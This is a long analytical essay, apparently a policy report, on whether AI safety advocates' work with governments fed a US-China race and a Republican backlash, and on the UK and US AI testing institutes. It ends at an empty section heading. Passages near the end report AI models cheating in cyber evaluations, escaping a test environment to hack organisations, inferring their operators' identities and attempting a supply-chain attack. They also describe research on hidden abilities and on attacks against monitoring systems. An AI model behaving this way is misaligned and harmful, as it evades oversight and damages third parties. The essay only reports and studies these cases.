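The defence is weakest when its proponents say that American officials had no choice because China was already racing to AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one project,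 which a serious state programme would probably require.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, presents China as less relaxed about AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI in advance, but they kept strict content rules and mandatory security assessments. Abiri also warns that outsiders must infer Beijing's intentions from public messages because its deliberations are secret.

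Both accounts are consistent with a government that badly wants to be strong in AI but has not committed to reaching AGI first. American officials were right to expect competition, but the idea of a race to AGI came largely from them or their advisers. Such a race could still happen. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the first line of Trump's plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

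### Does dropping safety rules help to win?

Abiri studies how the idea of an AI race is used to argue against regulation. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether giving up safety rules would make them more secure. He reasons that it would only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies down a lot, and getting ahead brings more security than the haste destroys.

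*Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds all three assumptions doubtful. The evidence against a lasting lead is the strongest. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, on top of their tenfold advantage in computing power. Yet in a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent between January 2024 and February 2025.

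Abiri's case that rules impose little burden is less convincing, because most of his examples come from other industries. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision got them approved 40 per cent faster than usual, but this is weak evidence of how burdensome it would be to test frontier models. One survey he presents as evidence about AI regulation asked investors about digital assets, which are mostly cryptocurrencies. To show that Chinese companies face rules too, he reports that China's security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, but that is a serious delay if leads in AI last only months.

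On security, he argues that a country that rushes also hands its rivals the same dangerous capabilities soon afterwards, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the long run it may deploy AI that nobody can control.

Abiri concludes that the case for deregulation survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. That fits the defence, but he tests whether the argument is sound, not why officials accepted it. His examples also include Anthropic, which told the government in 2025 that it supported efforts to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance", so a company with roots in the community was also helping to spread the story.

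### Whether, when and in what form

People who say governments would have pursued AI anyway usually mean that the AI safety community did not change whether they did. That is very probably true. Without the community, Washington would still have had Project Maven, and it would still have faced China's plans, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a great deal of lobbying. Several of these might each have been enough on their own.

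The community could still have changed when governments acted. Its experts were in place before ChatGPT was released, and the chip export controls came a month before the release. Acting a year earlier may matter a lot if researchers need that year to make AI safe. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT probably affected when governments acted more than anything the community told officials.

The AI safety community most visibly influenced the form of government action. The Biden administration's view of AI as a race with a single finish line, which China could be kept from reaching through control of chips, came partly from people close to the community. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI safety organisations, as well as companies, have used talk of existential risk and an arms race to justify looser safety standards for military AI. The article documents these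 arguments better than it shows that they changed any official's decision. Still, even a government that was always going to buy military AI could have required more or fewer safeguards.

To judge responsibility fairly, one has to ask, for each decision, what officials would have done if the same events had happened without the community's advice. The dispute here is about work with governments, so the founding of companies such as OpenAI falls outside it. Someone judging everything the community has done should include those companies, and may reach a harsher verdict.

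### An invented example

To illustrate partial responsibility with invented numbers, suppose that without the community's engagement, the chance of a state-led AI race is 80 per cent and the chance of competent public oversight is 20 per cent. With engagement, the chance of a race rises to 90 per cent and the chance of oversight to 60 per cent. Let H be the harm a race would do and B the benefit of oversight, measured in the same units.

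Engagement adds 10 percentage points to the chance of the harm and 40 to the chance of the benefit. It therefore does net harm only if

0.10H > 0.40B, or H > 4B.

If a race would do 100 units of harm and oversight would prevent 30 of them, engagement adds 10 units of harm on average and prevents 12, so it is worthwhile. If oversight would prevent only 20, engagement still adds 10 but prevents only 8, so it has backfired. A race is 80 per cent likely without the community in both cases, so knowing that governments would probably have raced anyway isn't enough to tell whether engagement backfired.

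The threshold is the increase in the chance of oversight divided by the increase in the chance of a race, and it moves a great deal when the estimates change:

| Chance of a race | Chance of oversight | Engagement does net harm if |
|---|---|---|
| 80% → 90% | 20% → 60% | H is more than 4 times B |
| 80% → 82% | 20% → 60% | H is more than 20 times B |
| 50% → 90% | 20% → 60% | H is more than B |
| 80% → 90% | 20% → 25% | H is more than half of B |

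Defenders believe something like the second row, that the race was coming anyway and the community left behind people who can restrain it. Critics can conclude that the work backfired either by blaming the community for most of the race (third row) or by doubting that its institutions achieved much (fourth row). The early state programmes are evidence against the third row, at least for a general race to be strong in AI, but they have no bearing on the fourth.

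The calculation also assumes that oversight is equally useful whether or not there is a race. If governments instead ignore their experts once a race begins, oversight helps only when there is no race. Assuming that oversight and a race are otherwise independent, engagement then raises the chance of useful oversight only from 4 per cent (20 per cent of 20) to 6 per cent (10 per cent of 60), and does net harm if H is more than a fifth of B. Whether officials listen to safety experts during a race may therefore matter more than whether the community helped to start one.

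Engagement could also make a race worse without making it more likely. If the chance stays at 80 per cent but the community's ideas make the race a quarter more harmful, the expected harm rises by 0.20H, and the threshold falls from 4 to 2. But a state-led race might replace a race between companies that would have happened anyway. H would then be only the difference in harm between the two, and it would be negative if governments were more careful than the companies.

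## Did partisan ties and closed-door work turn politicians against AI safety?

Safety experts can restrain an AI race only if politicians listen to them, and some people in the AI safety community suspect that the community's own methods led Republicans not to listen. This suspicion came up after the 2024 election in the comments on a short Effective Altruism Forum post by Luke Muehlhauser.

### Muehlhauser's list

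Muehlhauser listed the policy achievements of people who worried about AI, including export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, AI companies' safety policies, and help with drafting the EU AI Act. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, posted as lukeprog (2021), he described himself as the leader of Open Philanthropy's work in this field, so he knew much of this policy work from the inside.

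One critic replied that this work had probably done harm overall. The critic said that the export controls seemed to be driving the arms race between the US and China, and that the companies' policies had been largely ineffective and had delayed rules that didn't depend on companies supervising themselves. The critic thought the AI Act was very bad overall, but found it much harder to say what difference a little extra help with the drafting had made. The critic added that the list left out President Biden's executive order on AI, and called the order a major cause of polarisation over the risk of extinction.

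The critic blamed much of this on secrecy. Muehlhauser himself had written that political will was the scarce resource, and the critic thought only public argument could create it. In the critic's account, advisers who worked in private often could not discuss their real motives. To get anything done, they tied the risk of extinction to more immediate worries about AI, on which the parties already disagreed. When power changed hands, the new government had a reason to reject both.

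The critic called this "very much not a confident guess" and was least sure about the executive order. The critic also agreed that somebody has to do the unglamorous work of turning ideas into policy.

Later events have supported the complaint about company policies. In a responsible scaling policy, a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to halt development if it finds them. Someone who helped introduce the idea conceded in an April 2026 retrospective on LessWrong that it seems unlikely to work as intended. Most companies wrote weaker policies than Anthropic's, many policies never mention withdrawing a model, and Anthropic has since loosened its own. It is less clear that the policies delayed regulation. In California, supporters of binding rules cited the companies' promises as a reason to make them law.

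### Biden's executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and other matters that Democrats tended to care about more than Republicans did.

Even people who followed AI closely disagreed about whether the order was meant to prevent a catastrophe. Someone on an AI safety forum wrote that none of the risks the order addressed related to human extinction, except perhaps biological weapons. Caleb W replied by quoting the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which covers models that could seriously threaten national security, including by evading human control. If someone on that forum could overlook this clause, Republican staff in Congress probably did too.

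An advocate from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that drafted AI legislation, thought that going around Congress would predictably backfire, because a president can sign an order without a single vote from the other party. The advocate had urged colleagues to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. The order also needed later laws to do much good, since a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and then release it anyway. Issuing the order without Congress made those laws harder to pass.

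Another participant replied that Congress was unlikely to act soon, so an order appealed to anyone who thought time was short. The order also made it respectable to regulate how companies train models as well as how they release them. Companies that must report bad results also have a strong reason to avoid them.

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, so the advocate was right that it was fragile. But the revocation does not show that the order turned Republicans against measures they would otherwise have supported. A Democrat was president in 2023, and any federal action short of a law would have been associated with him. The community could have avoided that association only by not asking the government for anything until Congress was ready to pass a law.

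### Ngo on power and resistance

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, had offered a broader diagnosis before the election in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024). He argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members intend. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire people who share their concerns, and try to stop others from releasing research and models.

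He thought nobody gets much done without seeking some power, and that the community might often be right to seek it. But outsiders can't easily check its motives, and selfish people would behave much the same way. So outsiders look at who would gain power from a proposal and often resist it, even when the arguments for it are good. The resistance worries advocates, who try to gain more control, which provokes more resistance.

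Ngo expected this problem to be worse for AI safety than for most causes. Its supporters judge actions by their consequences, and power is useful for almost any consequence they might want. Many also believe that the rest of the world will act too late, and the movement has concentrated on elites. *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, supports part of this view. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the researchers found close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with outsized influence on policy. JWS, a regular on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with Ngo that the field had a "legitimacy problem".

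Ngo's main example was the dispute over open-source AI. When a company releases a model openly, anyone can download and alter it, and the company can't take it back. Many safety advocates wanted to restrict such releases, which brought them into conflict with the effective accelerationists, known as e/acc, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. In the comments under his post, Ngo argued that e/acc had been a collection of anonymous Twitter accounts, and that the safety community's hostility to open source was perhaps the biggest reason it became an organised political force. He had seen e/acc flags that applied the libertarian slogan "come and take it" to computer chips. He had also met principled libertarians who moved towards the accelerationists because they opposed SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill.

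One reader thought that people who passionately want AGI soon would have fought regulation anyway, and that any specific proposal would eventually have given them something to rally against. Ngo answered that Silicon Valley had quarrelled with Democrats for about a decade before it organised against them, so a grievance does not automatically produce a movement. When the reader asked for more evidence, Ngo said he had no clear evidence in mind, only impressions from knowing people on both sides. Another reader objected that Ngo was treating open source as the work of small groups of hackers, when Meta was the largest supplier of open models.

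A reader who later returned to the post gave it no credit. This reader argued that Americans have sorted themselves so thoroughly into two political camps that almost any issue divides them once it becomes prominent. Advocates can't get laws passed without making AI prominent, the reader reasoned, so they have to accept some polarisation.

Ngo's theory also doesn't easily explain why the Trump administration rejected the AI safety community but embraced most AI companies. He acknowledged that the companies seek power too, and thought that the public already distrusted them for it. Officials evidently tolerated power-seeking by people whose aims they shared, so disagreement about regulation probably mattered more than the community's structure.

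### SB 1047

The fight over SB 1047 in 2024 forced people in the AI world to take sides in public. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had attended salons where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. He introduced the bill in February with three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, supplied much of the bill's substance. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth movement, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wanted the state to build a computing cluster for academics. The bill included that proposal alongside the safety rules.

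*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) explains that the bill would have required developers of the largest future models to publish and follow safety plans, take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes such as an attack with biological weapons, be able to shut down models under their control, and get an outside audit every year. Supporters pointed out that most developers had already agreed to much of this voluntarily, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Opponents called the dangers alarmist fantasies and argued that the bill would devastate open-source AI and intrude on the federal government's responsibility for national security. Early drafts helped the opponents by including penalties for perjury and unfamiliar legal language that might have affected much of open-source development. Wiener amended the bill heavily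 before the final votes.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the most confrontational campaign against it. Anthropic supported it after the amendments, as did Elon Musk and the film actors' union, which mainly worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, saying that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

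The organised opposition to SB 1047 came mostly from investors and companies that the bill would have affected, along with researchers who feared for open source. Neither partisan ties nor secrecy explains it. One Democrat wrote the bill and another vetoed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it, as did her fellow Democrats Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who represent Silicon Valley in Congress. Republican voters in the poll supported it, and so did Musk, who was by then campaigning for Trump. Both sides argued about the bill publicly for months, in newspapers and on social media.

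The defeat did give some advocates a reason to move left. Several suggested next joining forces with unions, campaigners against disinformation and other critics of AI. Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, warned that AI safety could easily become "just another generic left-wing cause", and hoped it wouldn't. He thought people in the community generally favoured science and new technology and were sceptical of heavy state intervention in the economy.

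### Why the briefings stopped working

In the 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht attributed the loss of influence mainly to changes in what politicians wanted from experts. By 2025, politicians had learned something about AI, though less than they thought, so the introductory briefings that had won over Sunak no longer worked. That left ordinary lobbying, for which the AI safety community had few of the usual resources.

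Advisers also no longer looked neutral. A politician's staff could search online and quickly learn which side someone had taken on SB 1047, and many Republicans remembered AI safety as a form of Biden-era technology regulation. In 2023 an advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about the power of big companies. Leicht thought that by 2025 reframing a policy this way was not enough, because politicians would reflexively ask whether the other party had wanted the same policy the year before.

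Leicht then looked for other ways to influence politicians and found few. Safety rules do well in polls, but voters do not rank them among the issues they care about most. A party that adopts a cause will usually act on it when it next wins power, but Democrats had not campaigned on AI safety and hardly protested when Vance disowned it in Paris. Congress sometimes quietly passes bills that carry little political risk for either party, but rules that might slow the economy or help China are too controversial for that. Leicht concluded that AI safety was linked to Democrats closely enough for Republicans to punish it, even though the link was too weak to get Democrats to enact it.

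This fits the politics of early 2025 very well, but its account of the Democrats soon became dated. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had hacked other organisations, in one case after a model escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The office of Rep. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published a letter asking the Speaker of the House for hearings on the danger. Common Dreams reported that 18 other Democrats had signed it.

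The letter is evidence that alarming incidents can win politicians over without a catastrophe, which Leicht had thought possible but far from guaranteed. Republicans do not seem to have turned against the whole subject, although the absence of their signatures might suggest that the parties were moving further apart. By an AI safety advocate's count, 39 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and 18 of them were Republicans. Discussing the danger does not mean that they would vote for a law to address it.

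### Would Republicans have objected anyway?

The CAIP advocate who criticised Biden's order attributed most of the Republican opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done, not to the AI safety community. He reported that even in 2025, the Republican staff he spoke with weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. They were waiting to learn the Trump administration's official position, which he expected to see in the AI Action Plan that July. The plan's support for safety research and testing is consistent with his account.

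His evidence is only one person's impression, and staff may be more polite to a visitor than they are in private. It is still some evidence, because he wanted the community to work more with Republicans and could have strengthened his case by describing them as alienated.

If Republicans rejected AI safety because Biden had adopted it, the people who persuaded his officials to adopt it still bear some responsibility for the backlash. How much harm they did depends on what would have happened otherwise. Trump's supporters opposed regulation in many industries where effective altruists had not advised anyone, and they would probably have opposed binding rules on AI companies too. Advocates had a more realistic hope of protecting less controversial measures, such as government testing, and some of those survived.

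Industry influence is a second rival explanation. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, advised Trump on technology and economic policy and recruited staff for the administration's cost-cutting effort, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026), a group that campaigns against corporate influence. He had a financial interest in light regulation whatever the community did. But he also called the Biden administration's push to centralise AI "absolutely horrifying" in a 2024 video, as the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. The community's work may therefore have strengthened the opposition by giving a rich investor another reason to support Trump. Silicon Valley also had older quarrels with Democrats, so it is doubtful that AI policy was decisive.

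The accounts by Ngo, Leicht and the CAIP advocate include no clear case of a Republican who was open to safety measures and then rejected them because of who else supported them. One critic of SB 1047 did describe lawmakers changing their minds in 2024, but they came from different parties and countries. The critic said that these lawmakers had at first heard mainly from safety groups, and that they became more optimistic about AI as they learned more about the evidence. If that is right, advocates lost their early advantage because lawmakers became better informed, and they would have lost it however openly they had worked.

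### The vote on state AI laws

A better test of Republican opinion came in the summer of 2025. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and Republicans had put a moratorium into Trump's large budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked the kind of state laws that the AI safety community had turned to after its losses in Washington.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the moratorium collapsed within a few days. Republican governors and state senators had spoken out against it. On a Sunday, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise with Cruz that shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and artists' likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal research group close to the community, published an analysis of why the exemptions might not work. On Monday advocacy groups sent it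 to Senate leaders, and Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, two of Trump's best-known supporters, reportedly called Blackburn's office. She abandoned the deal late that day. Cruz saw that he would lose and joined the others, and the Senate removed the moratorium 99 to 1.

Senators felt less strongly than the margin suggests, since even the moratorium's main champion voted to remove it. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, gave safety groups a lot of credit but doubted that AI safety had become more popular. Blackburn had been willing to accept the moratorium as long as it spared laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, and many of the groups that opposed it cared mainly about those issues. Hashim thought a moratorium on only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed.

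His caution seems justified, but the vote is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the community's reputation had left it without influence among Republicans. Blackburn and her colleagues acted on an analysis from a group close to the community, and Bannon's allies pushed for the same outcome. Republicans could evidently work with AI safety groups when they shared a goal. The goal here was to preserve the states' right to regulate, which did not require any Republican to support a particular rule about extreme risks.

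### Attacks on the network

The Trump administration was much more hostile than Republicans in Congress. In November 2025, David Sacks argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has identified hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder now in prison for fraud. In March 2026, Sacks wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as his administration ended.

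In September 2026, some of the Trump administration's most senior figures attacked effective altruism by name, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that their critics called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI. By then Trump was dismissing most warnings about AI as fearmongering, which put him in conflict with industry leaders and Congress, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026, *Washington Examiner*).

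The community's closed-door work clearly gave these attacks material. People who share funders, move between the same organisations and prefer private advice to public argument are easy to present as conspirators. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, and Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, both present the community this way. More openness would have made such articles less damaging, though the donors would still have been few and rich. It probably would not have changed the administration's policy, because officials who want to dismiss a warning can nearly always find some reason to criticise the people who give it.

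In the April 2026 retrospective on LessWrong, the writer blamed the administration for most of this. After seeing the early election results in November 2024, the writer had thought AI governance would now be much harder, and felt that events had confirmed it. The new government had revoked or opposed many earlier policy advances and antagonised allies whose cooperation an international agreement would need. Some officials believed that all of AI safety was a plot by Anthropic to write the rules for its competitors.

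But the same author admitted that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, and wrote that the community hardly existed independently of the company. Readers called this an exaggeration, especially for policy work, where many other organisations are active. Still, if even a sympathetic insider finds it hard to separate the movement from one company, Republican officials are unlikely to do so.

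Another reader thought the retrospective's own tone was part of the problem, since it described the administration as stupid and corrupt. This reader also thought that a leading safety organisation would have gained a lot of credibility with conservatives if it had publicly taken up the evidence of racial bias in language models, which had upset them. That may be true, but a missed chance to win allies does not show that earlier work had made enemies.

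Critics who don't support the administration also distrust the community's power. In the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Matthew Petti argued in September 2026 that the movement makes AI less safe. If governments ban uncontrolled research, he wrote, a monopoly that answers to nobody will keep the technology, and the public will lose both its understanding of AI and the tools to defend itself. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that rich technologists embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Petti's objection is serious, because a licence for frontier AI would limit who may build it, and the leading companies are the most able to get one. But neither writer shows that any politician turned against safety measures they would otherwise have supported.

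Some advocates have begun to court the right openly. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). These advocates can expect suspicion, since Sacks responded to another group's appeal to conservatives, by Humans First, by calling it a shadowy campaign by effective altruists to turn the right against the AI industry.

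## What lasting capacity did early engagement build?

Defenders of the AI safety community's work with governments point mainly to what it left behind: two institutes that test frontier models, an international network and scientific report, and laws in three American states. In the invented example of a race and public oversight, engagement did more harm than good unless it made competent oversight much more likely. So whether the work backfired depends partly on how good these institutions are.

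### The British institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Sunak had been meeting safety advocates, and he chose the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce soon after Hogarth published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

AISI hired quickly. According to its progress reports, it took on leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had more than 30 people by May. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had co-written *AI Policy Levers* with CSET's Saif Khan. She also advises the prime minister on AI, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Security Institute*.

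AISI is the best example of something the community helped to build that would not otherwise have existed in the same form. After ChatGPT, any British government would probably have set up some body to study AI. But without the community's help, it seems much less likely that this body would have had the same staff, started as early and tested for loss of control.

In February 2025 ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, and the institute began to publish more on fraud, child abuse images and other crimes. But it kept working on the AI safety community's main concern. After the renaming, it released a test of whether models can copy themselves, studied how to catch models that hide their abilities, and checked whether models would sabotage AI safety research.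 In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants of a project on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. The project had £27 million from AISI and its partners, more than the American institute receives in a year.

In 2026, AISI ran tests that went well beyond what an outsider could do. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. It also attacked the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally to catch misbehaving models. Companies had to give it access for that work, and it needed staff who knew what to look for.

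Some of the results were uncomfortable for evaluators. AISI found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. An AI agent confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. The institute also found that tests which limit an agent's computing power can make it look less capable than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", which would make it harder for governments to test models well on a small budget.

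The testing also caused an incident. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this, and in October it published an investigation into why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on others through software they rely on. By then AISI had tightened its security and acknowledged that more work remained. A government that tests dangerous abilities creates some of the danger itself. This counts against the community's work, though probably only slightly, since the companies run similar models on a far larger scale.

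Officials can also use good measurements for purposes the evaluators did not intend. AISI found that recent open models, including China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Officials who worry about misuse will see that dangerous abilities spread quickly, while those who worry about China will see a shrinking lead, which is a reason to speed up in the simple model of racing.

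### The American centre

The Biden administration announced its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2024 it made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and was one of the AI safety community's most respected researchers, so the community's influence on the early staff was as clear as it was in Britain.

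The institute has since been renamed twice. The Trump administration left it out of the Paris summit, and in May 2025 Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft announcement that would have kept the word "safety". That June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead announced a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had begun calling all AI "super intelligence" (Croxton, *Super Intelligence*, 2026), so the new name does not mean that the centre deals with AI far beyond human ability.

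Lutnick's first renaming of the institute did less damage than advocates might have feared. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he said people needed somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

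That reading was generous. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes testing for national-security risks, but it directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and does not mention loss of control. It also includes resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring that the US dominates international standards. When the centre's chief of staff presented its work in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Two months later, NIST removed "safety" from the name of a consortium it runs with outside organisations and gave it the new goals of innovation and adoption, as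 The National (2026) reported.

The centre's daily work is closer to its original purpose than its stated mission is. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, one team studies reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and others measure how much models could help hackers or people making chemical and biological weapons. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

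The centre's published work leans towards competition with China. In late 2024 the British and American institutes reported jointly on their tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In July 2026 they reported jointly on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. The centre also published assessments of two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The reports on Chinese models are useful, but Americans will learn little from them about whether American models are dangerous.

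### Ten million dollars and no director

Congress gave the American centre $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, which argues that the centre needs far more, puts its operating budget at $15 million. The British institute's budget is about eight times the $10 million, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI, in a country with far fewer frontier companies to test.

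The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, citing The Hill, reports that in April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July. The Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to name a new director within weeks (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), but in November the head of NIST was still running the centre as well.

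Burns's removal is better evidence for a backlash than anything that happened in Congress, because an official lost a job in AI testing over a connection to a company with roots in the AI safety community. Still, the administration's quarrel was with Anthropic, and a technical expert from a company it liked might have kept the post. The episode also shows how hard it is to staff a government AI testing body, since most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or for organisations close to those companies.

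In the autumn the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since being closer makes the centre more useful to the president and easier for him to overrule.

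The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking why in August. By December, the claim that it had stopped publishing was too broad, because the centre had published advice on responding to incidents during training and testing. NIST was also asking for comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, but guides to testing do not replace reports of test results.

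### A bill to make the centre permanent

The American centre exists because successive administrations have chosen to keep it, so a president could close it without asking Congress. A bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would change that. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte thought $20 million was too little and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

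The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said at the same meeting that she would have supported the larger sum. She had opposed SB 1047, so her support suggests that politicians disagree less about testing than about regulation. In July, Kratsios told Obernolte that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte had already called it "a crucial hub for technical AI expertise" in a January statement praising its report on DeepSeek. Obernolte's praise and the committee's vote support Leicht's argument that advocates should have built expert institutions before asking for binding rules.

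The vote also showed that Republicans were willing to make a Biden-era safety institute permanent once it had a different name and a mission that included competition with China, so they did not reject everything the community had been involved in. But they were voting for a research centre, and the bill would not have stopped any company from releasing a model. The full House and the Senate still had to pass it. Even then, it would only have authorised spending, and Congress would have had to provide the money separately each year.

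### The network and the scientific report

In November 2024 the safety institutes of several countries formed an international network. China was not a founding member, which limits what the network can do about a race between the American and Chinese governments. By February 2026 the network, too, had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

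The network's work is technical. Its members tested AI agents together in July 2025, looking at fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. They published a list of agreed testing practices and open questions in February 2026 and met again in Seoul that July. AISI has also made separate agreements with Germany and Australia. If governments ever agree to limit frontier models, inspectors will need common ways of measuring them, which the network is slowly producing. There is no sign in its record that it has made such an agreement more likely.

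The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley had a wider reach. AISI coordinated it and published an interim version in May 2024, covering AI's progress, its risks and where experts disagreed. China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. The full report followed in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Governments can no longer easily excuse inaction by saying that nobody has summarised the evidence for them. But officials can accept a summary of the evidence and still act on their fears about rivals, as Sears found in his cases.

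### Laws in three states

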